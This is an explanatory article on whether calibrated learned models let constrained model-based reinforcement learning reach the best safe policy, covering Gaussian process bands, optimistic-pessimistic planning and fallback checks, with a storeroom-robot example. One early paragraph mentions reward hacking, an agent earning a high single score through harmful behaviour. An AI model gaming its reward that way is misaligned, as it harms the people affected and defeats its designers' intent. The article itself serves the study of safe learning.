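# Does a well-calibrated model make constrained model-based reinforcement learning converge to the best safe policy?

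## What is constrained model-based reinforcement learning, and what is claimed for it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, the cost, whose expected total must stay within a fixed limit. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and tries out actions in that model before it acts. Researchers combine the two for robots and other physical systems, where trials are slow and some mistakes cause damage. Much of the theory assumes that the learned model is *well calibrated*, meaning that its stated uncertainty covers the environment's true behaviour. The question is whether that assumption is enough for the agent to end up with the best behaviour possible within the cost limit.

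### A robot, a reward and a budget

A wheeled robot has to cross a storeroom to its charging station, with shelves in the way. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a similar example, in which the robot earns more reward the closer it is to its target and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The robot's position and speed make up the *state*. A motor command is an *action*, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the crossing, of fixed length, after which the robot goes back to the start. The *dynamics* are the function that gives the next state, up to noise, from the current state and action. Nobody has written down the dynamics for this robot on this floor, so the robot has to learn them by driving.

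Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three policies are worth considering.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Wide detour around the shelves | 60 | 0.01 |
| Slowly through the gap between them | 80 | 0.04 |
| Fast through the gap | 95 | 0.60 |

With a budget of 0.05 expected collisions per episode, the fast run is out and the slow passage is the best safe policy.

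If the two columns were combined into one score by subtracting points for each collision, someone would have to guess how many points to subtract. At 10 points per collision, the fast run still beats the slow passage by 89 to 79.6, but at 100 points the slow passage wins by 76 to 35. A collision budget avoids this guess because no amount of reward can make up for exceeding it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason for keeping reward and collisions separate: an agent with a single score may earn a high one through harmful behaviour, which the AI safety literature calls reward hacking.

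The formal name for such a problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Write s_t for the state at step t, a_t for the action, w_t for random noise and f* for the true dynamics, so that

s_{t+1} = f*(s_t, a_t) + w_t.

For any policy π and any dynamics function f, true or imagined, let J_r(π, f) be the expected total reward over an episode and J_c(π, f) the expected total cost. The task is to

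maximise J_r(π, f*) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π, f*) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. As and colleagues treat the reward and cost functions as known, so everything the agent lacks is in f*.

The constraint limits the average cost per episode, so a policy within budget can still hit a shelf in some episodes. If each collision has a cost of 1, the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number of collisions. A budget of 0.05 therefore also keeps the chance of any collision in an episode at or below 5%.

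### Planning inside a learned model

A model-based agent repeats three steps. It runs its current policy in the real storeroom for an episode and records every transition (state, action, next state). It then fits a model of the dynamics to all the transitions recorded so far. Finally, it plans by simulating many episodes in the model and adjusting the policy until the simulated reward is high and the simulated cost is within budget. It uses the new policy for the next real episode. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, count algorithms of this kind among the most data-efficient. Simulated collisions also cause no damage.

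The weak point is the planning step. A planner compares many policies and keeps the one with the best predicted result. A policy can have a good prediction because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose the robot has never driven fast near the shelves, and the fitted model, extrapolating from slow runs, underestimates how far the robot slides. The model then predicts 95 points and hardly any collisions for the fast run, and the planner picks it because of that error. With a constraint, the model can mislead the planner by understating cost as well as by overstating reward.

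Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if one ranks some policy A above another policy B and the other ranks B above A. The paper proves that, on any set of policies that includes all the small variations on some policy, a learned model is exploitable against the true one unless both rank every policy the same way or one of them rates all policies equally good. Learned models are therefore nearly always exploitable in this sense, though the proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions. A reversed pair also does not show that a planner will choose the worse policy or that the loss will be large.

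A second theorem in the same paper limits how strongly the two models can disagree about which of two policies is better. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of the next state for every state and action. If the effective planning horizon is no longer than 11 steps, one model cannot rate the first policy higher by more than 1 point while the other rates the second higher by more than 1 point. Small errors compound, so a long plan needs a very accurate model. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the horizon only to 101 steps.

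Model bias is an older term for the root of the problem. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) attributes it to picking one model from the many that fit the data and treating it as certain. The natural remedy is to keep all the models that fit.

### Noise, ignorance and the plausible set

Keeping the whole set means separating two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise, such as the wheels slipping by a slightly different amount on every run, which would continue however much data the robot collected. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more. The robot's braking near the shelves is uncertain because it has hardly braked there, and a few runs would remove most of that uncertainty. Curi and colleagues observe that most practical algorithms distinguish the two when they fit the model but average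 over both when they plan, so the distinction can't guide the choice of policy.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the border often depends on the chosen class of models. For example, slip that appears random in a model that includes only position and speed may be predictable in a model that also tracks the dust on the floor.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) also shows, with a small construction, that whether more data reduces an agent's ignorance depends on where the data is collected. A hidden coin decides the outcome at location 1 and has no influence at location 0. An agent that samples only at location 0 knows no more about location 1 after a million observations than it did at the start, while a single observation at location 1 reveals the coin. A robot whose budget keeps it away from the shelves can face the same problem.

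Most of the theory expresses epistemic uncertainty as a band. After n episodes the model supplies, for every state and action, a best guess μ_n of the next state (leaving out the noise) and a width σ_n, which is typically small where the robot has driven often and large where it has not. Gaussian processes, the statistical models behind most of the proofs, give both by formula. A factor β_n scales the width. The *plausible set* consists of all dynamics functions f for which

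|f(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_n(s, a) at every state s and action a,

with the inequality holding separately for each component of the state. Suppose the best guess is that full throttle from a standstill moves the robot 0.50 metres in one step, with σ_n = 0.03 and β_n = 2. Every function in the set then puts that movement between 0.44 and 0.56 metres. A function that gives 0.60 there is out, however well it fits elsewhere.

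The model is *well calibrated* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f* lie within the bands at every state, action and episode at once. Curi and colleagues assume this condition, and Wendl and colleagues build their safety guarantee on it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains how the condition helps keep a single step safe: if the model's set of possible next states always includes the true one, and every state in that set is safe, then the true next state is safe as well.

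The words "at once" make this condition stronger than requiring each band, taken alone, to contain the truth with probability 95%. Under that weaker condition, the bands in a storeroom with a thousand spots could miss at fifty of them on average, and a single miss can mislead a planner drawn to overly optimistic predictions. Under the stronger condition, if δ is 0.05 and a hundred robots each learn from scratch, we should expect at least ninety-five of them never to have a band that misses, anywhere in the storeroom, from the first episode to the last. The guarantees don't hold for the rest. The definition doesn't limit the width of the bands, so a model with bands as wide as the storeroom is also well calibrated.

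### What forecasters mean by "calibrated"

In forecasting, calibration is a weaker property. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give the usual definition for numerical predictions, which is that outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals about 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to learned dynamics, so that an event with a predicted probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, their agent reached state-of-the-art performance with half the data of the previous leading method.

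Calibration is still an average over the places in the recorded data, however, and a planner may visit those places in different proportions. Suppose nine in ten of the robot's recorded transitions come from the open floor and the rest from beside the shelves. A model whose 90% intervals contain every outcome on the open floor and miss every outcome beside the shelves is right 90% of the time, so it passes the calibration test at that level. If the planner then chooses a route along the shelves, the intervals are wrong for nearly the whole trip.

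The two senses also differ in what the interval has to contain. A forecaster's interval is meant to contain the observed outcome, noise included, whereas the band around μ_n is meant to contain f* itself. The forecaster's property can be checked by counting how often fresh observations fall inside the interval, but f* is never observed directly, so there is no such simple check for the band. The two senses are still connected in practice, because Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not calibrated in general and suggest the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues as a way to satisfy the joint condition. Whether average coverage can satisfy that condition is a question for the neural-network versions of these algorithms.

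### A safe result, safe learning and the best safe policy

People want several things from an agent of this kind, and these are easy to confuse. One is a safe final policy, meaning that the policy the agent has when learning stops meets the budget. Another is safety in every episode, which requires J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d for each policy π_n that the agent runs on the real system. A third is convergence to the best safe policy, which concerns reward as well as safety and requires that the agent's policies come to earn as much reward as any policy within the budget can.

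No two of these are equivalent. A robot that always takes the wide detour is safe in every episode and has a safe final policy, but it never earns more than 60 points when 80 are available. A robot that rams the shelves for five hundred episodes and then settles on the slow passage does reach the best safe policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that many algorithms for CMDPs are like the second robot, in that they ensure safety only at convergence and may break the constraint before then. The paper's own method is meant to meet the budget in every episode, stop after a finite number of episodes, and have a nearly optimal policy at that point. The paper illustrates this with a car that must find its way between tyres to a goal without knowing how it handles.

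To be safe from the first episode, the agent needs at least one policy that is already known to be safe, like the detour, before it has any data. As and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has one, and they suggest getting it from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

Wendl and colleagues accept low reward during learning, but not unsafe behaviour, and they still measure the lost reward. The final policy's shortfall in reward against the best safe policy is its *simple regret*, and the shortfall summed over all episodes of learning is the *cumulative regret*. A robot that spends a thousand episodes on the detour, gathering data, and then switches to the slow passage has a simple regret of zero and a cumulative regret of 20,000 points.

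### The conjecture of 2022

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, brought these pieces together in an algorithm with the name LAMBDA. The slides for their conference talk give the idea in a line: be optimistic about the rewards and pessimistic about the costs. *Optimism* here means scoring a policy's reward by the most favourable plausible model, and *pessimism* means scoring its cost by the least favourable one. If M_n is the plausible set after n episodes, the agent looks for the policy π that

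maximises max J_r(π, f) over f in M_n, subject to max J_c(π, f) ≤ d over f in M_n.

Different models generally attain the two inner maxima. Suppose that across the plausible models the slow passage earns between 70 and 90 points and causes between 0.02 and 0.20 expected collisions. The optimistic estimate of its reward is then 90 points, and the pessimistic estimate of its collisions is 0.20. The budget of 0.05 rules the passage out until the upper end of the collision range falls within it. As acknowledged in the slides, the maxima can't be computed exactly for models of any substantial size, so LAMBDA uses estimates.

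As, Usmanova and colleagues assumed that the true model is in the plausible set, the set of models that the data have not ruled out, and conjectured that combining optimistic reward with pessimistic cost would then work well. Their experiments supported this, but they did not prove that the agent converges to the best safe policy, and they left safety during learning as an open problem.

Some parts of this claim could be true even if others are false. The first question is under what conditions a learned model contains the true dynamics with a provable probability. If it does, the next questions are whether pessimism keeps every episode within budget, and whether optimism leads the agent to the best safe policy or leaves it with a worse one. Any proof of convergence must also specify which policies the "best" one is compared with and how many episodes the search takes. The remaining topics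 are the neural networks that LAMBDA and its successors use in place of the models in the proofs, and the case in which the true dynamics, f*, were never in the model's set.

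## When is a learned model provably well calibrated?

The bands of a well-calibrated model must contain the true dynamics everywhere, including at speeds and positions the robot has never tried. Recorded transitions alone can't guarantee this, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of transitions and disagree elsewhere. A proof therefore needs an assumption about how the robot's behaviour in one state relates to its behaviour in another. Such a proof exists for Gaussian processes, and the safety theorems of As and colleagues, Wendl and colleagues, and Vignola and colleagues all build on it.

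### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, here functions of a state-action pair z. The designer supplies a prior mean μ(z), the best guess before any data, and a *kernel* k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the function's values at z and z′ vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where s is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The function's values are strongly correlated at inputs much closer than ℓ and nearly uncorrelated at inputs several ℓ apart.

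After n episodes of T steps, the robot has nT readings. Let y be the list of readings, m the list of prior guesses at the same inputs, K the table of kernel values between every pair of those inputs, k(z) the list of kernel values between them and a new input z, and σ_w² the variance of the noise. The posterior mean and variance are then

μ_n(z) = μ(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z).

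The first line corrects the prior guess by a weighted sum of the differences between the readings so far and what the prior predicted for them. The second line subtracts from the prior variance the uncertainty that the readings remove. Each component of the state has its own GP.

Suppose a simulator supplies the prior mean, and the unknown function gives how many centimetres farther than simulated the robot slides in one step at each speed. Take k(z, z) = 1, a length scale of 0.5 m/s and a noise variance of 0.25. The robot brakes at 1.0 m/s and slides 1.0 cm farther than simulated. The new estimate of the function at that speed is 1.0/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80 cm, with a variance of 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20. The robot brakes again at the same speed and slides 0.6 cm farther than simulated.

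| Speed | Estimate and σ before any data | After one reading at 1.0 m/s | After two readings at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0 ± 1 cm | 0.80 ± 0.45 cm | 0.71 ± 0.33 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 0 ± 1 cm | 0.49 ± 0.84 cm | 0.43 ± 0.82 cm |
| 2.0 m/s | 0 ± 1 cm | 0.11 ± 0.99 cm | 0.10 ± 0.99 cm |

Even with unlimited readings at 1.0 m/s, σ at 1.5 m/s would still be about 0.80 cm, so the robot has to move faster than 1.0 m/s to reduce it further.

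The variance formula doesn't include the readings y, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, σ depends only on where the robot has been. If the robot had slid 9 cm too far, the estimate would have changed a lot, but σ would be the same. A badly chosen kernel can therefore give narrow bands around a wrong estimate.

### What the norm bound rules out

Each kernel k defines a family of functions called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The family consists of all finite sums Σ α_i k(·, z_i), where k(·, z_i) is a bump at input z_i and α_i is its weight, together with the limits of these sums. Every member has a norm, which for a finite sum is the square root of Σ α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j) over all pairs i and j.

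Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, treat the norm as a measure of smoothness, and an inequality of theirs explains why. When k(z, z) = 1, a function g in the family satisfies

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ ‖g‖ · √(2 − 2k(z, z′)).

With the kernel from the sliding example, a function that changes from +1 cm to −1 cm between two speeds 1 m/s apart has a norm of at least 1.5. The norm is at least 4.1 if the speeds are 0.25 m/s apart, and at least 20 if they are 0.05 m/s apart. A function with a sudden jump, such as the robot's speed dropping to zero the instant it touches a shelf, has no finite norm under this kernel.

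The theorem assumes that the norm of the unknown function is at most some known number B. As and colleagues place this condition on each component of f*. Vignola and colleagues place it on f* − μ, so a good simulator allows a smaller B. In the sliding example, B = 2 means that the true excess is at most 2 cm at every speed, and only the most gradual of the three swings above is possible.

### The theorem

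Chowdhury and Gopalan proved their bound for a single unknown function. Vignola and colleagues state it for a robot whose state has d_x components. If the noise is Gaussian and every component of f* − μ has a norm of at most B, set

β_n = B + √(2(γ_nT + 1 + ln(d_x/δ))).

Then the GP is a well-calibrated model, and the chance that its bands ever miss the true dynamics is at most δ.

The two parts of β_n correspond to two sources of error in the proof. One would remain even if the readings had no noise, because the GP pulls its estimate towards the prior mean. In the example, the estimate moves only four fifths of the way to the first reading, so a true excess of 2 cm, read without noise, would give an estimate of 1.6 cm. This error is at most B σ_n(z), which here is 0.89 cm.

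The other source is the noise, which contributes at most σ_n(z) times a single number at z. That number summarises all the noise so far and doesn't depend on z, so one probability statement can cover the whole storeroom. To cover all episodes as well, Chowdhury and Gopalan construct from the noise a quantity whose expected value never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever passes 1/δ is at most δ. The argument still holds when the robot chooses its next input based on earlier readings, as any learning agent does.

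The term γ_nT is the *information gain*, the most information about the function that the GP can get from nT readings. It equals the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²) over all choices of nT inputs. In the sliding example, one reading gives 0.80, two readings at very different speeds give 1.61, and two at the same speed give only 1.10. For the squared exponential kernel on a bounded region of dimension D, Chowdhury and Gopalan state that the gain from N readings grows no faster than (ln N)^(D+1). For Matérn kernels, which allow less smooth functions, the gain can grow like a power of N. The last term, ln(d_x/δ), comes from splitting the failure probability δ among the components of the state.

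For a robot with four state components, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is 7.5 when the information gain is 10 and 16.5 when it is 100. Requiring higher confidence increases β less. At an information gain of 10, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises β only from 7.5 to 8.2.

Although β grows with the data, the bands tighten wherever σ shrinks faster than β grows. The simplest case to compute is an excess slide known to be proportional to speed, so that k(z, z′) = zz′ and only the slope is unknown. Suppose speeds run up to 1 m/s and the robot takes all its readings at that top speed, with a single state component and, as before, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a noise variance of 0.25.

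| Readings | β | σ at 1 m/s | Half-width of the band, βσ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.447 cm | 2.28 cm |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.156 cm | 0.85 cm |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.050 cm | 0.29 cm |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.016 cm | 0.10 cm |

The first row gives a slightly looser limit than having no data, because B = 2 alone already limits the excess to 2 cm. Under the squared exponential kernel, the newest band is also wider than the old one at speeds the robot never tries, because σ stays near 1 while β grows. Wendl et al. and As et al. avoid this by intersecting the bands from all episodes so far. The intersection never widens, and it still contains f* because the theorem covers every episode at once.

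The size of β matters a great deal in practice. Chowdhury and Gopalan compare their formula for β with one from 2009, √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where t is the number of readings. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 10, the older formula gives about 1,700 at the thousandth reading. Theirs gives 7.3, for a single function and noise of unit size. Work on tighter bounds continues. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared a new bound with two earlier ones in a safe controller. When data were scarce, the controller's success rate was up to 1.1% higher with one of the older bounds, but the new bound did better than both when data were plentiful.

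### What the designer must know in advance

Chowdhury and Gopalan's algorithms need to be given the kernel, B and R, a limit on how widely the noise can spread. R multiplies the square root in their version of β. It is missing from the formula above because Vignola and colleagues give the GP the true noise variance. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2018), which used the same kind of band for transition functions, replaces R with the noise level divided by the noise standard deviation that the GP assumes. This ratio is 1 when the two match. Wendl and colleagues also assume known Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change from one input to the next.

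The noise level is the easiest of these to estimate from data, since the robot can repeat one manoeuvre many times and measure the spread of the outcomes. Choosing the kernel requires a judgement about which inputs should produce similar outputs, and Chowdhury and Gopalan leave the case of an unknown kernel to future work.

B is the main difficulty. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm. A computer can find the function with the smallest norm that passes exactly through a set of noise-free readings. Since f* passes through the same readings, its norm is at least as large. For example, readings of +1 cm and −1 cm at speeds 0.25 m/s apart show that B must be at least 4.1. No number of readings gives an upper limit on the norm, because f* could have a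 narrow spike between two of them.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineering knowledge doesn't fill the gap either. They studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a machine by trying only settings that a GP certifies as safe. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, and so lost the guarantee. The large constants in the 2009 formula may be one reason. A modern β is usable but still contains B, so it solves only part of the problem.

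If B is too small, the guarantee no longer applies. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that too large a B can make the bands so wide that the algorithm never certifies anything new, and that B must be set before the first trial, when safety already matters.

Some recent work tries to estimate B anyway. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) computes a deliberate overestimate from data and proves safety for the tuning algorithm that uses it. Readings alone give only a lower limit on B, so any such method needs a further assumption. Wenzel and colleagues assume that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Their method tracks how the smallest possible norm rises as the samples get denser, then extrapolates to the limit. It needs noise-free samples from anywhere in the domain, taken safely. That is realistic for a controller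 that already runs on a computer, but not for a robot with slipping wheels. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) presents a faster form of GP regression with its own band, which also requires both B and R.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to avoid the norm bound B. Their algorithm bases safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, because an engineer can often get the Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulator. Assuming a Lipschitz constant is weaker than assuming a norm bound. With the squared exponential kernel, any function with norm at most B has slope at most B/ℓ, but a function with a kink can have a gentle slope and no finite norm.

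### Why one-step bands are enough for long plans

The theorem covers a single step, from one state and action to the next state, while a plan may run for fifty steps. Curi and colleagues note that their method needs calibration only for one-step predictions. This is enough because the plausible set contains whole functions. If f* is one of them, simulating an episode of any length with f* gives the same distribution of outcomes as the real episode, so the true expected cost of any policy is among the costs that the plausible models predict. A model that directly predicted the robot's position fifty steps ahead would need a separate guarantee for that prediction.

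Coverage carries over to long plans, but precision may not. Vignola and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart two dynamics functions f and f′ can be in the expected cost of a policy:

|J_c(π, f) − J_c(π, f′)| ≤ T · C_max · E[Σ ‖f(s_t, a_t) − f′(s_t, a_t)‖ / σ_w],

where C_max is the highest cost of a single step and the sum runs over the T steps of an episode. If the two functions never differ by more than e in one step, the right-hand side is at most T² C_max e/σ_w. With fifty steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, that is 2,500 e/σ_w. To fix the expected number of collisions to within the storeroom budget of 0.05, e would have to be at most 0.00002 σ_w, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre if the noise has a standard deviation of half a centimetre. This is a worst-case bound, and real robots probably need far less precision, but it gives an idea of how much data a guarantee can demand.

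Gaussian noise keeps the bound quadratic in T because it blurs two slightly different next states into heavily overlapping distributions. Vignola and colleagues say their result extends to a broader class of noise if the dynamics, costs, rewards and policies are all Lipschitz, but the amount of data required then grows exponentially with episode length.

### Two weaker conditions

Chowdhury and Gopalan treat f* as a fixed function and use the GP prior only to build the bands. A Bayesian would instead start with a prior over possible dynamics that gives positive weight to the truth.

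With a finite list of candidates, this condition gives a strong guarantee. Suppose the robot has a thousand candidate models, each with prior weight 0.001, and one of them is exactly right. Misleading noise can lower the true model's posterior weight, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior weight is at most δ, by the same kind of argument that handles the noise in the theorem. If δ is 0.05, the robot can keep every model whose posterior weight is at least 0.00005, and with probability at least 95% the true model is never dropped. Setting this cut-off requires knowing the true model's prior weight. A 95% credible set, which holds the most likely models up to a total weight of 95%, contains the true model 95% of the time on average over true models drawn from the prior. It doesn't guarantee that coverage for a particular true model, such as the one that describes the robot's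 storeroom floor.

With continuous functions, a GP prior gives every single function a weight of zero, so the condition has to be about functions *near* the truth. Vignola and colleagues use a result of this kind. They draw M functions from the prior and ask how large M must be for at least one of them to lie within a distance ζ of f* everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. A sufficient number is

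M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random draw, for one state component, stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, one component needs about 440 draws and four components need about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. The formula also brings B back. To know how much prior weight lies near the truth, the designer again has to know how complex the truth might be.

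*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, which introduced LAMBDA, uses an even weaker condition. The true model must lie within the *support* of a set of plausible models, from which the algorithm samples using an approximate posterior. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values that are possible under it. LAMBDA's posterior is a bell curve over the weights of a neural network, and every value is possible under an ordinary bell curve with some spread in every direction. The assumption could then hold whenever some setting of the weights reproduces the environment, however improbable that setting is under the posterior.

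LAMBDA uses the highest predicted cost among a few sampled models. If models close to the truth have 0.1% of the posterior weight, five samples will include one of them about 0.5% of the time. The support condition would hold even if these models had only a millionth of the weight, and the condition doesn't provide a failure probability δ that a safety proof could use.

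## How does the agent choose a policy, and why does calibration keep it safe?

In each episode, LAMBDA's programme picks the policy π with the highest optimistic reward among those that satisfy the pessimistic constraint, max J_c(π, f) ≤ d over all f in the plausible set M_n. ACTSAFE, the algorithm of As and colleagues, solves the same programme in its later phase, after an earlier phase that only gathers data. The objective only ranks the policies that the constraint allows, so safety depends on the constraint alone. Both the objective and the constraint require a search over infinitely many dynamics functions, and this search is much easier for reward than for cost.

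### Optimism as an extra control input

A simpler planner would average a policy's reward over the plausible models. Curi and colleagues show how this can fail on a task where a motor must swing a hanging pendulum upright. The agent earns reward only near the top and is penalized for motor effort, so doing nothing scores zero. While the model is still uncertain, the average predicted reward of a swing is too low to outweigh the penalty. The agent therefore leaves the pendulum hanging and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. An optimistic agent tries the swing if at least one plausible model predicts enough reward to outweigh the penalty. In their simulations, every method solved the task when there was no penalty for effort, but only the optimistic agent solved it at the highest penalty.

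*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for optimism in data collection. Its planner picks a plausible model under which the agent reaches informative states. The agent visits those states if the real trajectory follows the plan, and if the trajectory deviates a lot, the deviation also provides information about the dynamics.

The difficulty is in computing the most favourable model. Curi and colleagues solve it by writing every plausible function as

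f(s, a) = μ_n(s, a) + β_n σ_n(s, a) η(s, a),

where each component of η lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, full throttle from a standstill moved the robot 0.50 metres by the best guess, with σ_n = 0.03 and β_n = 2. The formula then gives 0.50 + 0.06η metres, so η = 1 means 0.56 metres and η = −1 means 0.44. Choosing a plausible model is the same as choosing a value of η for every state and action. Since the policy already fixes the action in each state, η only has to depend on the state.

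That gives η the same form as a policy, so the planner can treat it as one. In simulation, a robot with two motor commands and four state components has six controls. Two drive the motors, and the other four choose where each component of the next state lands within its band. An ordinary planner can then maximise reward over all six. The real robot sends only the two motor commands, because the other four controls exist only in simulation. Curi and colleagues call these four "hallucinated controls" and their algorithm H-UCRL.

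The method works because the policy and η are both chosen to increase reward. Under the cost constraint, the planner searches for a policy with a low cost, while η is chosen to make that policy's cost as high as possible. The worst η may change each time the policy does, so the problem becomes a two-player game, and adding controls to an ordinary planner no longer solves it. Algorithms for constrained problems therefore replace the largest plausible cost with an estimate, and the safety proof shows which estimates are acceptable.

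### The proof of safety

Let π_n be a policy that satisfies the constraint in episode n. Then

J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ max J_c(π_n, f) over f in M_n ≤ d.

The second inequality is the constraint. The first holds because f* is in M_n, and a maximum is at least as large as every value it ranges over. The proof uses calibration only in this step. If the bands miss f* somewhere, the real cost may be higher than under any plausible model, and the proof does not bound it.

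The bands hold everywhere at once, so they remain valid even though the planner uses the data to choose π_n, and a single failure probability δ covers all of learning.

The safety proof doesn't involve the reward. In its earlier phase, ACTSAFE replaces the reward with the model's uncertainty so that the agent explores unfamiliar states, and the safety argument stays the same.

An estimate of the largest plausible cost is acceptable if it is never too low. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* uses the highest cost among five sampled models as its estimate. This can't exceed the maximum over all plausible models and may be well below it, so a policy can pass the test with a real cost above d.

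Vignola and colleagues test each policy on their M samples from the GP prior, but with a safety margin. After every episode they clip each sample to the current bands. A sample that moves the robot 0.60 metres at full throttle, where the band ends at 0.56, becomes one that moves it 0.56. A policy must then satisfy

J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every sample f^m, with Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x T² C_max/σ_w.

If M is large enough, at least one sample probably lies within ζ of f* everywhere, and clipping can't move it further away while f* is inside the bands. The margin Δ_ζ is the largest possible difference in expected cost between two functions that close, so the real cost is at most d − Δ_ζ + Δ_ζ = d. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ instead of 1 − δ because f* may fall outside the bands, or no sample may land within ζ of it.

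### Why the agent also needs a safe policy to start with

The proof covers any policy that satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't show that such a policy exists. Suppose that, before the first episode, the plausible models predict between 0.01 and 0.90 expected collisions for the slow passage between the shelves, and between 0 and 0.04 for the wide detour. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may take the detour. If the detour's upper estimate were 0.08, no policy would qualify, even though the model would still be well calibrated and the detour really causes only 0.01 collisions per episode.

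Staying parked is a safe policy for the robot in the storeroom because a parked robot has no collisions, but the robot learns nothing about driving from it. An aircraft in flight can't use even this policy.

The papers fill this gap in slightly different ways. The certified safe set in ACTSAFE retains the policies that As and colleagues assume are safe from the start, even if the model alone is not enough to certify them. Vignola and colleagues make the stronger assumption that at least one policy stays below the budget, by some margin, under every function that the prior knowledge allows. In the sliding example, with B = 2, these are the functions within 2 cm of the simulator at every speed. That policy's worst-case cost cannot rise as the robot learns, because intersecting the bands from successive episodes only removes models. The robot therefore has at least one certified policy in every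 later episode, as long as the bands contain the true function.

Sometimes there is no such policy. For their experiments with camera images, As and colleagues point out that a neural network with random initial weights can't ensure safety. They therefore let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without counting violations, and require safety only afterwards. On a real robot, that period would need a padded room or a person ready to switch the robot off.

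### SOOPER checks the way out at every step

The programme certifies a whole policy before the episode begins. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, instead lets the robot run a learned policy without certifying it, and checks at every step that the robot can still afford to abandon it. The robot needs a *fallback*, a cautious policy that stays within budget under every model that was plausible at the outset. At each step t, it does the following:

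1. It adds up the cost so far in this episode, c_t.
2. It takes the action that the learned policy proposes and computes Q_t, the pessimistic cost of carrying out that action and then following the fallback to the end.
3. If c_t + Q_t is less than d, it carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, it follows the fallback for the rest of the episode.

The rule is easier to follow when the cost can build up gradually. Suppose the robot pays 1 for every step it spends within 20 cm of a shelf, with a budget of 5 per episode. The learned policy drives through the gap, and the fallback backs out and takes the detour. (Wendl and colleagues discount later costs, which this example leaves out.)

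| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost of the proposed action, then the fallback | Sum | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Proposed action |
| 20 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Proposed action |
| 24 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | Proposed action |
| 25 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.6 | Fallback until the end |

The robot switches in time at step 25. The sum of 5.6 is over budget, but it includes one more risky action, which the robot doesn't take. The check at step 24 had already allowed 2.8 units for that step and for switching to the fallback at step 25. The robot used 1 unit on step 24, so the fallback is expected to use at most 1.8, and the expected total is at most 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. Each check includes an allowance for switching at the next step, and calibration guarantees that this allowance is large enough.

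If the robot never switches, its total cost stays below d for the whole episode. An episode can exceed d only after the switch, when the fallback happens to incur more cost than its average.

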